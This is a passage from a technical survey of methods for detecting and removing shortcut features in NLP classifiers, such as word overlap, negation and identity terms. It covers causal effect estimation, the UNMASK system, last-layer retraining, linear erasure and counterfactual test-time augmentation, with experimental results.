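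In SNLI, the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to". To test whether models pick up such weak cues, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. The model gave the associated label a higher probability for words with high z than for words with low z, by 8 to 15 points on average. Single words are unnatural inputs, so this does not establish how much those words matter in a full sentence.

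By the same analysis, if edits affect each feature independently, the edited examples are free of single-word artifacts when about half of the edits reverse the label. Edits to BoolQ questions came close, with a median of 43%, and almost none of their words had a significant link to the answer. Edits to film reviews always reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. This rule applies only to the edited examples, so training on originals and edits together can still work, as in the earlier "horror" example. Gardner and colleagues warn that human edits never fully meet the independence assumption.

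Using more writers reduces shortcuts in a dataset only if the writers have different habits. A single language model may write a whole generated dataset, and using several models may not help, because earlier work on hypothesis-only classifiers found that different models leave similar patterns.

### Balancing too little and too much

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes a dilemma: too little balancing leaves shortcuts in the data, and too much removes meaningful signal. A dataset of four tiny reviews illustrates it:

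| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| good | Positive |
| not good | Negative |
| bad | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

"Good", "bad" and "not" each occur once with each label, so each has an information gain of zero, but the full review still determines the label. A model should learn from the combination of words in this example, but in a real dataset an equally informative combination could be a shortcut, such as "sleeping" together with a premise about sport. A filter that checks only single words would miss this shortcut. Balancing combinations too would catch it, but would also require as many positive as negative reviews that say "not good", which would remove the evidence for the label.

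Filtering also fails when a word or phrase appears with only one label. In SNLI, "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions, so a filter can break the link between phrase and label only by removing every example that contains the phrase, and the model then learns nothing about it. Generation can supply the missing entailments, which is its main advantage over filtering and reweighting.

Balancing every word also lowers accuracy on the original test set. Gardner and colleagues accept that the link between "amazing" and praise helps a system that only has to classify ordinary film reviews, but they want to remove it to test whether a system understands language.

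### Errors in the generated examples

A generated example can have the wrong label. One positive review began "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast", and an automatic method that swaps words for their opposites changed the first word to "Fortunately". This was meant to make the review negative, but it was still positive. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and proposes a less constrained method, in which a version of GPT-2 trained only on text of the opposite sentiment writes a new sentence that must mention the same things as the original, such as the film's plot devices. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and found that only about half of the results from the better-performing version of their method had changed sentiment as intended.

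Neither z nor information gain can detect such errors, because both use the label the method assigned. If half of the "positive" rewrites are still negative, the counts look balanced even though the model trains on wrong labels.

Adding generated data can lower accuracy on the original test set only slightly. Howard and colleagues added 4,732 generated sentences to 8,173 original ones and trained RoBERTa-base. Accuracy on the original film-review test set fell from 93.22% to 92.66%, while accuracy on human-edited reviews rose from 92.07% to 95.03%. Training with human edits instead gave similar accuracy on the original test set (92.63%) but reached 97.34% on the edited reviews. This comparison favors the human edits because the same project produced both the training edits and the edited test reviews.

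Later methods check labels in different ways, each with its own bias. The RoBERTa-large model that filters GPT-2's sentence pairs was trained on the original data, so it may reject correct examples that contradict a shortcut, the ones most needed. Román Jaimes requires two judges to agree, but one of them is the model that wrote the edit. The judges must also treat anything the premise does not mention as absent from the scene. This suits SNLI's image captions, but on MNLI it would turn many neutral pairs into contradictions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively evaluate how accurately their language model breaks text into triples and rebuilds it, and that the simplification could introduce new shortcuts.

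## Finding shortcuts and testing whether a model uses them

Most debiasing methods start from a list of suspect features, usually chosen because they correlate with the label. A correlation doesn't show whether the feature affects the correct label or whether the trained model relies on it. For example, film reviewers often include a rating such as "8/10", which predicts sentiment well. In an ambiguous review the rating is useful evidence, so a model that ignores it loses accuracy. Correction is also unnecessary if the model already gives the rating the right weight.

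### Estimating a feature's effect on the label

A feature's average effect, written τ below, is the average change in the correct label when the feature is added to a text and nothing else changes. A dataset contains each text either with the feature or without it, so the other version's label has to be estimated. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (Bansal and Sharma, 2023) compares three ways to do this.

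The direct way is to train a classifier g and compare its outputs with and without the feature. If g has learned a shortcut, however, the estimate includes it. The other two ways add a correction:

τ̂ = average of [ g(x, 1) − g(x, 0) ] + average of [ α(x, t) · ( y − g(x, t) ) ]

Here x is the rest of the text, t is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and y is the label. The second term adds back the classifier's errors, weighted by α. If a text like x contains the feature with probability p, then α is 1/p when the feature is present and −1/(1 − p) when it is absent. Errors on unusual combinations of text and feature therefore get the largest weights, and a classifier that overuses a feature makes most of its errors on those combinations.

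These weights have the same weakness as inverse-probability reweighting. The word "kill" almost never occurs in a cheerful comment, so p is close to zero in such comments and a single example can dominate the estimate. The third method, the *Riesz estimator*, trains a network to output α directly, without dividing by an estimated probability.

Bansal and Sharma tested all three methods on online comments with a planted word whose true effect was 50 percentage points. When only about 5% of texts broke the link between the word and the rest of the comment, the BERT-based estimates were off by 17.4 points with the direct method, 31.4 with inverse probabilities and 1.5 with the Riesz estimator. When only 1% of texts broke the link and the smaller DistilBERT replaced BERT, even the Riesz estimate was off by 15.6 points. For ratings in film reviews, whose true effect is unknown, the Riesz estimator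 lowered BERT's estimate from 71.9 points to 52.5.

### AutoACER: matching the model to the estimate

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, in *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023), use such estimates to train a classifier. Their method, AutoACER, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = task loss + R · Σₐ average of [ f(xₐ) − f(xₐ′) − τ̂ₐ ]²

The sum runs over the suspect features. For each one, f(xₐ) is the model's output on the original text, f(xₐ′) is its output after an edit changes the feature, and τ̂ₐ is the estimated effect of that change on the label. R sets the strength of the penalty.

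Suppose the estimated effect of a high rating is 0.5, and the rating raises the model's probability of "positive" from 0.2 to 0.9. The change is 0.7, so the penalty is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04. A model whose probability rose by only 0.3 would receive the same penalty for underusing the rating. If the target effect were zero instead of 0.5, the penalty would be 0.49 for the first model and 0.09 for the second.

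The estimates become unreliable when the correlation is strong. The table shows Riesz estimates for features whose effect should be zero. The columns give how often the feature matches the label or, in the synthetic text, another cause of the label.

| Data | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, all causes recorded | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, one cause hidden | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
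| Tweets, with the author's race as the feature | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Kumar and colleagues argue that AutoACER tolerates such errors as long as it ranks the features correctly. Their proof covers a linear classifier in which the penalty on each feature's weight is multiplied by 1/|τ̂|. If a real feature has an estimated effect of 0.6 and a shortcut wrongly gets 0.3, the multipliers are 1.7 and 3.3. With one feature of each kind and a strong enough penalty, the best classifier uses only the real one. With more features, the estimated effects of the real ones must exceed those of the shortcuts by a margin. The proof does not cover the squared penalty above, which treats the estimate as a target, so an estimate of 0.37 for race would train the model to respond to race.

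In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues still found that AutoACER reduced reliance on the unwanted feature. When GPT-3 rewrote race-specific wording in the tweets, AutoACER's predictions changed less than those of any other method. Its accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. On the synthetic text with a hidden cause, it had the highest accuracy at every correlation strength. An earlier method by Mouli and Ribeiro, which classifies each feature as spurious or not, missed the planted shortcut in that text once the correlation reached 80%. These accuracies give majority and minority groups equal weight, so they do not measure the loss of accuracy on an original test set.

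AutoACER has no guarantee when the label causes the text, as it does in MNLI. A feature can also matter in every example and still have an average effect of zero. In the earlier example of the reviews "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", adding "not" turns one positive review negative and one negative review positive. The average effect of "not" is therefore zero, and the penalty would train the model to ignore the word. The probability of necessity that Joshi and colleagues use would be 100% here, because it counts changes in either direction.

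### Choosing between majority and minority groups

Bansal and Sharma control the learned effect by adding data. Their method, *feature-effect augmentation* (FEAG), makes a copy of each text with the feature added or removed and uses the estimated effect to assign the copy's label. The larger the effect, the more likely the label is to change. Training then minimizes

loss = average loss on original texts + λ · average loss on edited copies

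where λ sets the weight of the copies. The user can replace the estimated effect with another value. A value of zero treats every copy as a shortcut-changing edit and favors the minority groups, the examples in which the feature points to the wrong label.

They tested this on film reviews with ratings, replacing ratings of 7 to 9 with a marker and deleting ratings of 2 to 4. The marker alone predicts sentiment with 90% accuracy. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. Group DRO, included for comparison, trains the model to do well on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

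| Training | All reviews | Negative, low rating | Negative, high rating | Positive, low rating | Positive, high rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 98.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 99.9 |
| FEAG, estimated effect | 89.4 | 95.5 | 15.3 | 43.3 | 99.3 |
| FEAG, effect set to zero | 89.3 | 94.6 | 33.3 | 46.8 | 97.3 |
| Group DRO | 82.3 | 79.4 | 55.6 | 68.0 | 90.7 |
| Marker deleted | 78.7 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 69.3 | 76.7 |

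Setting the effect to zero instead of using the estimate raises accuracy on negative reviews with high ratings by 18 points and lowers it by about one or two points in each majority group. Overall accuracy barely changes. Neither setting removes the shortcut, since a model that isn't given the marker does far better on those reviews. That model's overall accuracy is ten points lower, because it has to rely on the text, which is less informative than the rating.

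Using zero is not always better for minority groups. In comments where "kill" was correlated with toxicity, using the estimated effect gave 79.7% overall and an average of 66.3% across the four groups. Using zero gave 78.9% and 65.9%, and ordinary training gave 79.4% and 65.2%.

The estimate also depends on the annotators. In a dataset of online comments, Bansal and Sharma estimate that "gay" raises the probability of a toxic label by 22.3 points, more than "racist" does (14.6). They suspect annotator bias, which a model that matched the estimate would copy. A user may therefore have good reason to set the word's effect to zero, whatever the estimate.

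### UNMASK: finding patterns and editing them out

UNMASK, the 2026 system by Ravuru and Srivastava, addresses the other question, whether a trained model relies on a feature. It also finds the candidate features itself:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 MNLI pairs, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair.
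2. Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, checks each rule against examples, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty ones. Removing duplicates and broken rules reduced 625 candidates to 172.
3. A statistical test looks for links between each rule and each label, corrects for the number of tests and repeats the test on held-out pairs. UNMASK then ranks the surviving rules by strength of association, coverage and precision, and keeps ten.
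4. GPT-4o edits each pattern out of real examples. The rule itself confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.
5. The classifier predicts on both versions, and UNMASK measures the change in the probability of the label associated with the pattern:

Δp = P(associated label | edited pair) − P(associated label | original pair)

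A pattern counts as used if this probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level in a paired test. One full run cost about $10 in model fees.

The strength of association is measured by an *odds ratio*, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. If 60% of pairs with a pattern and 30% of pairs without it are contradictions, the ratio is (0.6/0.4) / (0.3/0.7) = 3.5. The table shows six of the ten patterns, with the average change for BERT.

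| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Δp, in points | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT |
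| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

As noted earlier, the edits confirmed nine patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and these counts were the same in all three training runs. A simpler check tests whether a model predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong. It had flagged all ten patterns on both BERT and RoBERTa, so only the edits showed a difference between the models.

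Of the nine patterns, three measure word overlap and most of the others involve negation or absolute words, so they are not nine separate shortcuts. When several patterns occur in one example, GPT-4o removes them together, so each Δp is an upper limit on that pattern's own effect.

BERT may still use the pattern that failed on both models, although Ravuru and Srivastava consider the result consistent with a model that does not. BERT's average change of 7.4 points is larger than the changes for two of the patterns confirmed on BERT, but it comes from only 27 distinct examples. They put the test's power at 0.34, so it would miss an effect of that size about two times in three.

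The test also depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label (45 of 50 on MNLI and 49 of 50 on toxic comments). But an edit can satisfy a rule without removing the underlying cue. In one example, the original hypothesis was that no temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style, and the edited version was that they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The negation rule lists "can't" but not "cannot", so this edit counts as removing the negation. Δp may therefore understate how much the model relies on negation.

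### When a pattern expresses the label

On two sentiment datasets, IMDB and SST-2, UNMASK selected rules that look for words such as "brilliant" and "awful". There were enough examples to test eight rules on IMDB and five on SST-2, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. BERT's probability changed by an average of 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the label records. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the remaining text still expressed it. The result shows that BERT did not need those particular words, but it may still use them when they are present.

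They also tried debiasing on the eight IMDB patterns, although the model did not use them as shortcuts. Most methods left accuracy within half a point of the original 92.07%, but erasing the patterns from the model's representation lowered it to 72.22%.

UNMASK does not measure whether a feature affects the label. Ravuru and Srivastava treat word overlap and negation in MNLI as logically independent of the correct answer, while Joshi and colleagues classify both as necessary features. If the probability BERT assigns to entailment falls after an edit reduces overlap, this could mean that BERT uses a shortcut, or that a paraphrase with fewer shared words is harder to understand.

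The same ambiguity arises with CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not. UNMASK confirmed all ten patterns it selected there on both models. Six contain words for religious, racial or sexual identities, which should not by themselves make a comment toxic. But the largest change, 66.8 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are reasonable evidence of toxicity.

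### Retraining only the last layer

UNMASK's rules can also sort training examples into groups by label and pattern, which several debiasing methods require. One such method is *last-layer retraining*, or deep feature reweighting, from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). A classifier converts its input into a list of numbers, and its last layer weights those numbers to score each label. The method trains the whole model as usual, then freezes the other layers and trains a new last layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common.

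This works if the model has learned the real signal but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested that assumption on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, with the background matching the type of bird 95% of the time. An ordinary model scored 73.8% on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, it scored 93.7% on its worst group, close to the 94.7% of a model trained on balanced data. The model had learned to recognize the birds, even though it often followed the background.

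For text, they retrained BERT's last layer on held-out data with known groups. The averages below weight each group by its share of the training data, so they estimate accuracy on the original distribution.

| Dataset and shortcut | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, negation | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments, identity terms | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

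Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Towards Robust Text Classification*, avoid the need for group labels by treating training examples that the first model gets wrong as the minority and giving them more weight. They also encourage the new last layer to rely on features whose removal changes the prediction. In a single run, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 75.2% on MNLI and 70.7% on CivilComments, compared with published scores of 67.9% and 57.4% for ordinary training. Average accuracy was 1.7 and 2.6 points lower. They call the selected features causal, but removing a feature inside the model tests only whether the model uses it, so a strong shortcut could also pass.

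### Erasing a feature from the representation

*Linear erasure* changes the numbers that reach the last layer so that no linear classifier can recover the feature from them. *LEACE* (2023) gives formulas for doing this with the smallest possible change. The simplest version assumes that each example's feature value is known:

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

X is the representation, Z is the feature, Σ_XZ is their covariance, and Σ_ZZ⁺ is the inverse (or pseudoinverse) of the feature's covariance. For a yes-or-no feature, the formula removes the difference between the two groups' averages. Suppose half of the sentence pairs have high overlap, and one number in the representation averages 3 for those pairs and 1 for the rest. The formula subtracts 1 from that number in the first group and adds 1 to it in the second, so both groups average 2. The standard version of LEACE learns a similar correction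 from labeled examples and does not need the feature's value at prediction time.

Erasing the overlap feature can also remove information that is useful for the task. Entailments have more overlap than other pairs on average, so removing the average difference between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs also removes part of the difference between entailments and other pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a successor, SPLINCE, that erases the feature but preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label.

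### Older methods retested with UNMASK's patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava used the confirmed patterns to compare several debiasing methods. On MNLI, they used HANS to test for the overlap shortcut. On CivilComments, they measured worst-group accuracy over the 16 combinations of two labels and eight identities. The first column of results gives the change, in points, in BERT's accuracy on the original MNLI test data. The other columns give scores in percent.

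| Method | MNLI change, BERT | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments worst group, BERT | CivilComments worst group, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 52.41 | 74.48 | 58.97 | 55.66 |
| Product of experts | −0.9 | 63.84 | 78.01 | 65.96 | 64.88 |
| Product of experts with reweighting | within 1.2 | 64.99 | 78.56 | 64.66 | 61.81 |
| Last-layer retraining | −3.4 | No gain | No gain | 71.84 | 72.12 |
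| Linear erasure (LEACE) | about −15 | 57.34 | 71.57 | 65.41 | 64.55 |

The best method on HANS uses product of experts, which trains the main model together with a shortcut-only model, and adds inverse-probability weights for each combination of label and pattern. It raises BERT's HANS score by 12.58 points and keeps MNLI accuracy within 1.2 points of ordinary training. RoBERTa starts much higher and gains 4.08 points. After debiasing, BERT still does poorly on non-entailments, scoring 55.5% on lexical overlap, 34.7% on constituents and 19.3% on subsequences. The lexical overlap score also varies by about 18 points between training runs.

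Linear erasure lowers MNLI accuracy more than any other method. It raises accuracy on most HANS non-entailments but lowers accuracy on the entailments to 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, compared with above 97% for every other method. For RoBERTa, this loss outweighs the gain, so the overall HANS score drops.

Last-layer retraining works best on CivilComments. It raises BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% and lowers its average accuracy from 92.59% to 90.99%. The worst-group result is similar to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with human-labeled groups.

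### Why the ranking reverses

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the kind of shortcut. On CivilComments, the main shortcut links a set of identity words to one label, and the representation already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so a new last layer only has to give the identity words less weight. On MNLI, the patterns are spread across three labels, and the correct answer depends on how words combine. If the frozen layers do not represent who visited whom, reweighting their output cannot supply that information. Product of experts trains the whole model, so it can learn new features.

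A related limit is that a network can compute a useful feature in an early layer and discard it before the last one, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They retrain the classifier on features selected from all layers and report large gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

The difference between tasks may not be the whole explanation, because the two studies also disagree about MNLI. Both measured BERT's worst-group accuracy on groups defined by negation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that last-layer retraining raised it by nearly nine points, while Ravuru and Srivastava found that it fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues balanced held-out data on negation alone, and they report that held-out data works significantly better than reused training data. Ravuru and Srivastava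 balanced training data on all their confirmed patterns at once. When they tried the original recipe's settings, BERT's MNLI accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 79.7% over three runs, while RoBERTa's stayed near 87.4%. The method's failure on MNLI in their study may therefore come partly from the choice of data and from BERT's instability.

Lower reliance on the patterns did not guarantee a better HANS score either. On MNLI, last-layer retraining reduced the average size of BERT's Δp by 62% and product of experts reduced it by 52%, but only product of experts improved the HANS score. A model that had only become less confident would also show smaller changes in probability.

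Whether better patterns help also depends on the method used to remove the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK's patterns on CivilComments with lists of single words chosen by how strongly they correlate with the label. With last-layer retraining, UNMASK's patterns gave 71.84% worst-group accuracy, compared with 68.19% for the best word list. With product of experts, they gave 65.96%, compared with 69.34% for a simple word list. In that case, UNMASK's patterns improved accuracy on harmless comments about all eight identities but lowered it on toxic comments about them.

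## Averaging predictions over edited copies of the input

People who use a language model through an API usually have no labeled data and cannot retrain the model or change its representation, but they can change the input. The easiest change is to add an instruction to ignore the shortcut, but this works poorly. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared each answer with the same model's answer to a version that mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between the two answers, in log-odds.

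| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer from a redacted version added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the models' average preference for some groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the models gave without information about race and gender. Running the model separately on text with race and gender redacted avoids this problem.

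Matton and colleagues propose *counterfactual test-time augmentation*, which also uses edits instead of instructions. It makes one copy of the input for each value of the shortcut, runs the unchanged model on every copy and averages the predictions. Unlike subtraction at prediction time, it needs no estimate of what the model would predict from the shortcut alone.

### Which weights to use

The averaged prediction is

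f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) · M(xₛ)

Here xₛ is the input edited to set the shortcut to s, M(xₛ) is the model's probability of "yes" for that copy, and the weights wₛ(x) add up to 1. If the shortcut is gender, a biography has two copies, one about a man and one about a woman. With perfect edits, these copies are the same whichever gender the original had, so the original gender can affect the result only through the weights. The predictor is therefore shortcut-invariant if the weights depend only on the rest of the text.

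To find the best weights, Matton and colleagues assume this causal graph:

> label → label-relevant content → text
>
> shortcut → text
>
> label ↔ shortcut (correlated, but neither causes the other)

The graph comes from Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. They proved that the best shortcut-invariant predictor is the best predictor for data in which label and shortcut are independent, and they reweighted the training data to imitate such data. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging can produce the same predictor without retraining if the weights are

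wₛ(x) = P(shortcut = s | label-relevant content of x)

with the probability taken from the training data. Each copy gives the probability of "yes" for that content and one shortcut value. Averaging these according to how often each value accompanies the content gives the probability of "yes" for the content alone.

Suppose 95% of the "no" examples in the training data have shortcut value A and 95% of the "yes" examples have value B. By the earlier log-odds formula, A lowers the log-odds of "yes" by log 19, about 2.94, and B raises them by the same amount. The table shows this effect for three texts. The true probability is the probability of "yes" given the label-relevant content.

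| True probability | Copy with A | Copy with B | Equal weights | Best weights for A and B | Result with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.022 | 0.891 | 0.46 | 0.68 and 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.174 | 0.987 | 0.58 | 0.23 and 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.997 | 0.75 | 0.095 and 0.905 | 0.95 |

For the second text, the weight for A is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.23. Equal weights rank the three texts correctly but pull every prediction toward 50%, so the model is underconfident. Matton and colleagues prove that the ranking is correct for any fixed weights, because a higher true probability raises the prediction for every copy. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) describes an earlier version that averages predictions over the values of a protected attribute, with fixed weights based on how common each value is overall.

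The proofs require every shortcut value to occur with both labels in the training data. If A had occurred only with "no" and B only with "yes", the predictions for the two copies would be 0 and 1 for every text, so the average would not depend on the content.

### Estimating the weights from token probabilities

The best weights depend on the training data, which the user doesn't have. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability that the model assigns to each copy as a piece of text, which is the product of its token probabilities:

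wₛ(x) = P_model(xₛ) / Σₜ P_model(xₜ)

The sum in the denominator covers all the copies. If most paralegals in the training data were women, a model that learned from that data should assign a higher probability to a description of paralegal work with "she" than with "he". The ratio between the two probabilities gives the weights.

This fails if the model has learned the link between shortcut and label without learning how the texts are distributed, as can happen when fine-tuning trains it to predict only the answer. It also fails if the edited copies differ in length or fluency. For example, if one copy needs an extra word to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 100, that copy's probability falls by a factor of 100 for a reason unrelated to the label.

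Matton and colleagues therefore run three checks on a batch of unlabeled test examples. Their combined method, Select-CTTA, uses the token-probability weights if the batch passes all three and equal weights otherwise.

- **Shortcut strength.** Changing the shortcut must shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.5 on average, for the pair of values that differ most. Below that, all weights give nearly the same prediction. In the example above, the shift is 5.9.
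- **Weight collapse.** No shortcut value may have a median weight above 0.8. If the same value gets most of the weight in nearly every example, the cause may be the wording of the edits instead of the content.
- **Alignment.** The weight on the shortcut value that favors "yes" must rise with the average log-odds of the copies, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5. In the table, the weight on B rises from 0.32 to 0.905 as the true probability rises.

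They fixed these thresholds before running the checks on any experiment. Strict thresholds are safer because rejecting good weights in theory harms only calibration, while accepting bad ones can also harm the ranking.

### Matched, balanced and reversed test data

The experiments use the six models and two planted shortcuts described earlier: a user's opinion in math grading and gender in occupation prediction. Each model is tested on three versions of the same 2,600 solutions or 582 biographies. In the *matched* version, the shortcut is linked to the label as in training, so it serves as the original test set. In the *balanced* version, the shortcut carries no information about the label. In the *reversed* version, which serves as the probing dataset, the two labels swap their shortcut patterns.

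The earlier results for these tasks came from models fine-tuned to predict only the answer. The table below shows results for models fine-tuned to predict every token, including the input text. As before, the scores are AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5 and a score near 0 means the ranking is backwards.

| Task | Method | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math grading | Ordinary prediction | 0.961 | 0.563 | 0.062 |
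| | Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| | Token-probability weights | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| | Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| | Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.707 | 0.703 | 0.688 |
| Occupation | Ordinary prediction | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| | Equal weights | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| | Token-probability weights | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| | Select-CTTA | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.930 |
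| | Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

On reversed data, Select-CTTA raises AUROC from 0.062 to 0.725 in math grading and from 0.271 to 0.930 in occupation prediction. On matched data, it lowers AUROC from 0.961 to 0.725 in math grading and from 0.988 to 0.921 in occupation prediction. Its math score is the same on all three versions of the test data because swapping the opinion sentence is an exact edit, so each version produces the same edited copies.

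Fine-tuning on balanced data gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss on matched data comes from giving up the shortcut. In math grading, it loses slightly more than Select-CTTA (0.254 compared with 0.236), so averaging seems to add nothing to the loss. In occupation prediction, it loses only 0.030, compared with 0.067 for Select-CTTA. More than half of Select-CTTA's loss on that task therefore comes from the method, the imperfect edits or the underlying biased model.

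The token-probability weights do better in math grading than the theory allows, since equal weights should already give the best possible ranking. Matton and colleagues suggest that the weights act as a second prediction of the label, with different errors from the classifier's. The balanced models are also a weak reference here, since they reach about 0.79 when fine-tuned to predict only the answer.

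With answer-only fine-tuning, Select-CTTA always chose equal weights. It scored 0.676 in math grading and 0.945 in occupation prediction on all three versions, while the token-probability weights scored about 0.65 and 0.81. In math grading, the loss on matched data was 0.288, compared with 0.178 for balanced fine-tuning. Averaging can recover only what the model has learned about solutions, and training puts less pressure on the model to learn how to grade them when following the user's opinion nearly always works.

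When the training data contained no shortcut, Select-CTTA did not lower AUROC. With all-token fine-tuning, it scored 0.724 in math grading, compared with 0.706 for ordinary prediction, and 0.950 in occupation prediction, compared with 0.949.

### Calibration and the decision threshold

A model can rank texts well and still give them the wrong probabilities. *Expected calibration error*, the main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.58 for 100 texts and 80 of them are positive, the gap in that group is 0.22.

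In occupation prediction with all-token fine-tuning, Select-CTTA lowered this error from 0.572 to 0.051 on reversed data, while equal weights lowered it only to 0.176. On matched data, Select-CTTA raised it slightly, from 0.038 to 0.055. In math grading, the error fell from 0.894 to 0.152 on reversed data but rose from 0.011 to 0.152 on matched data.

Poor calibration can also lower accuracy. With answer-only fine-tuning, Select-CTTA classified only 52.1% of the solutions correctly on reversed data, compared with 71.5% for balanced fine-tuning. This is partly because two of the three possible user opinions make the model more likely to predict "correct". In the training data, the user called 47.5% of the correct solutions correct and was unsure about another 47.5%, but each of these opinions accompanied only 2.5% of the incorrect solutions. By the log-odds formula, a solution whose true probability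 of being correct is 0.20 would get an average prediction of 0.56 over the three copies, and the model would accept it.

For the same reason, a copy that looks neutral may not be neutral. Matton and colleagues also tried using only the copy in which the user is unsure. With all-token fine-tuning, this gave an AUROC of 0.700, the same as with equal weights. But the calibration error was 0.447, because "unsure" was as strong a sign of a correct solution as "correct".

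They also tested a correction, similar to subtraction, that runs the model on texts with the same shortcut value but no useful content, then divides the real prediction by the result. In occupation prediction with all-token fine-tuning, it scored 0.933 on reversed data, slightly above Select-CTTA, but only 0.804 on matched data. A shortcut-invariant predictor would score about the same on both, so the gap looks like over-correction.

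### Out-of-Context prompting

Models can rely on these shortcuts without fine-tuning on biased data. Before fine-tuning, the six models averaged an AUROC of 0.948 in math grading when the user's opinion matched the label and 0.113 when it was reversed. Select-CTTA scored 0.609 in both cases, so most of the models' apparent skill on matched data came from using the opinion. In occupation prediction, the models scored 0.814 and 0.762 without Select-CTTA, and 0.792 in both cases with it.

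An earlier method for such models is *Out-of-Context prompting*, from Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*. The model being debiased also does the editing:

1. It rewrites the text to hide the shortcut, such as every sign of a person's gender.
2. It rewrites the result to include a randomly chosen value of the shortcut.
3. It predicts the label from the new text.
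4. It repeats these steps, usually three times, and takes a majority vote.

With two genders and three random draws, all the copies have the same gender a quarter of the time. This adds noise but does not favor the original gender.

The method aims for *stratified invariance*, which means that within each group of examples, the predictions have the same distribution whatever value the shortcut is set to. When the label causes the text, each group contains the examples that share a label, which gives the same-label condition that Veitch and colleagues derived. To keep the label intact, the rewriting prompts include it as "secret information". The true label is unknown at test time, so the model supplies its own guess. If the shortcut made that guess wrong, the rewritten text can carry the error into the final prediction.

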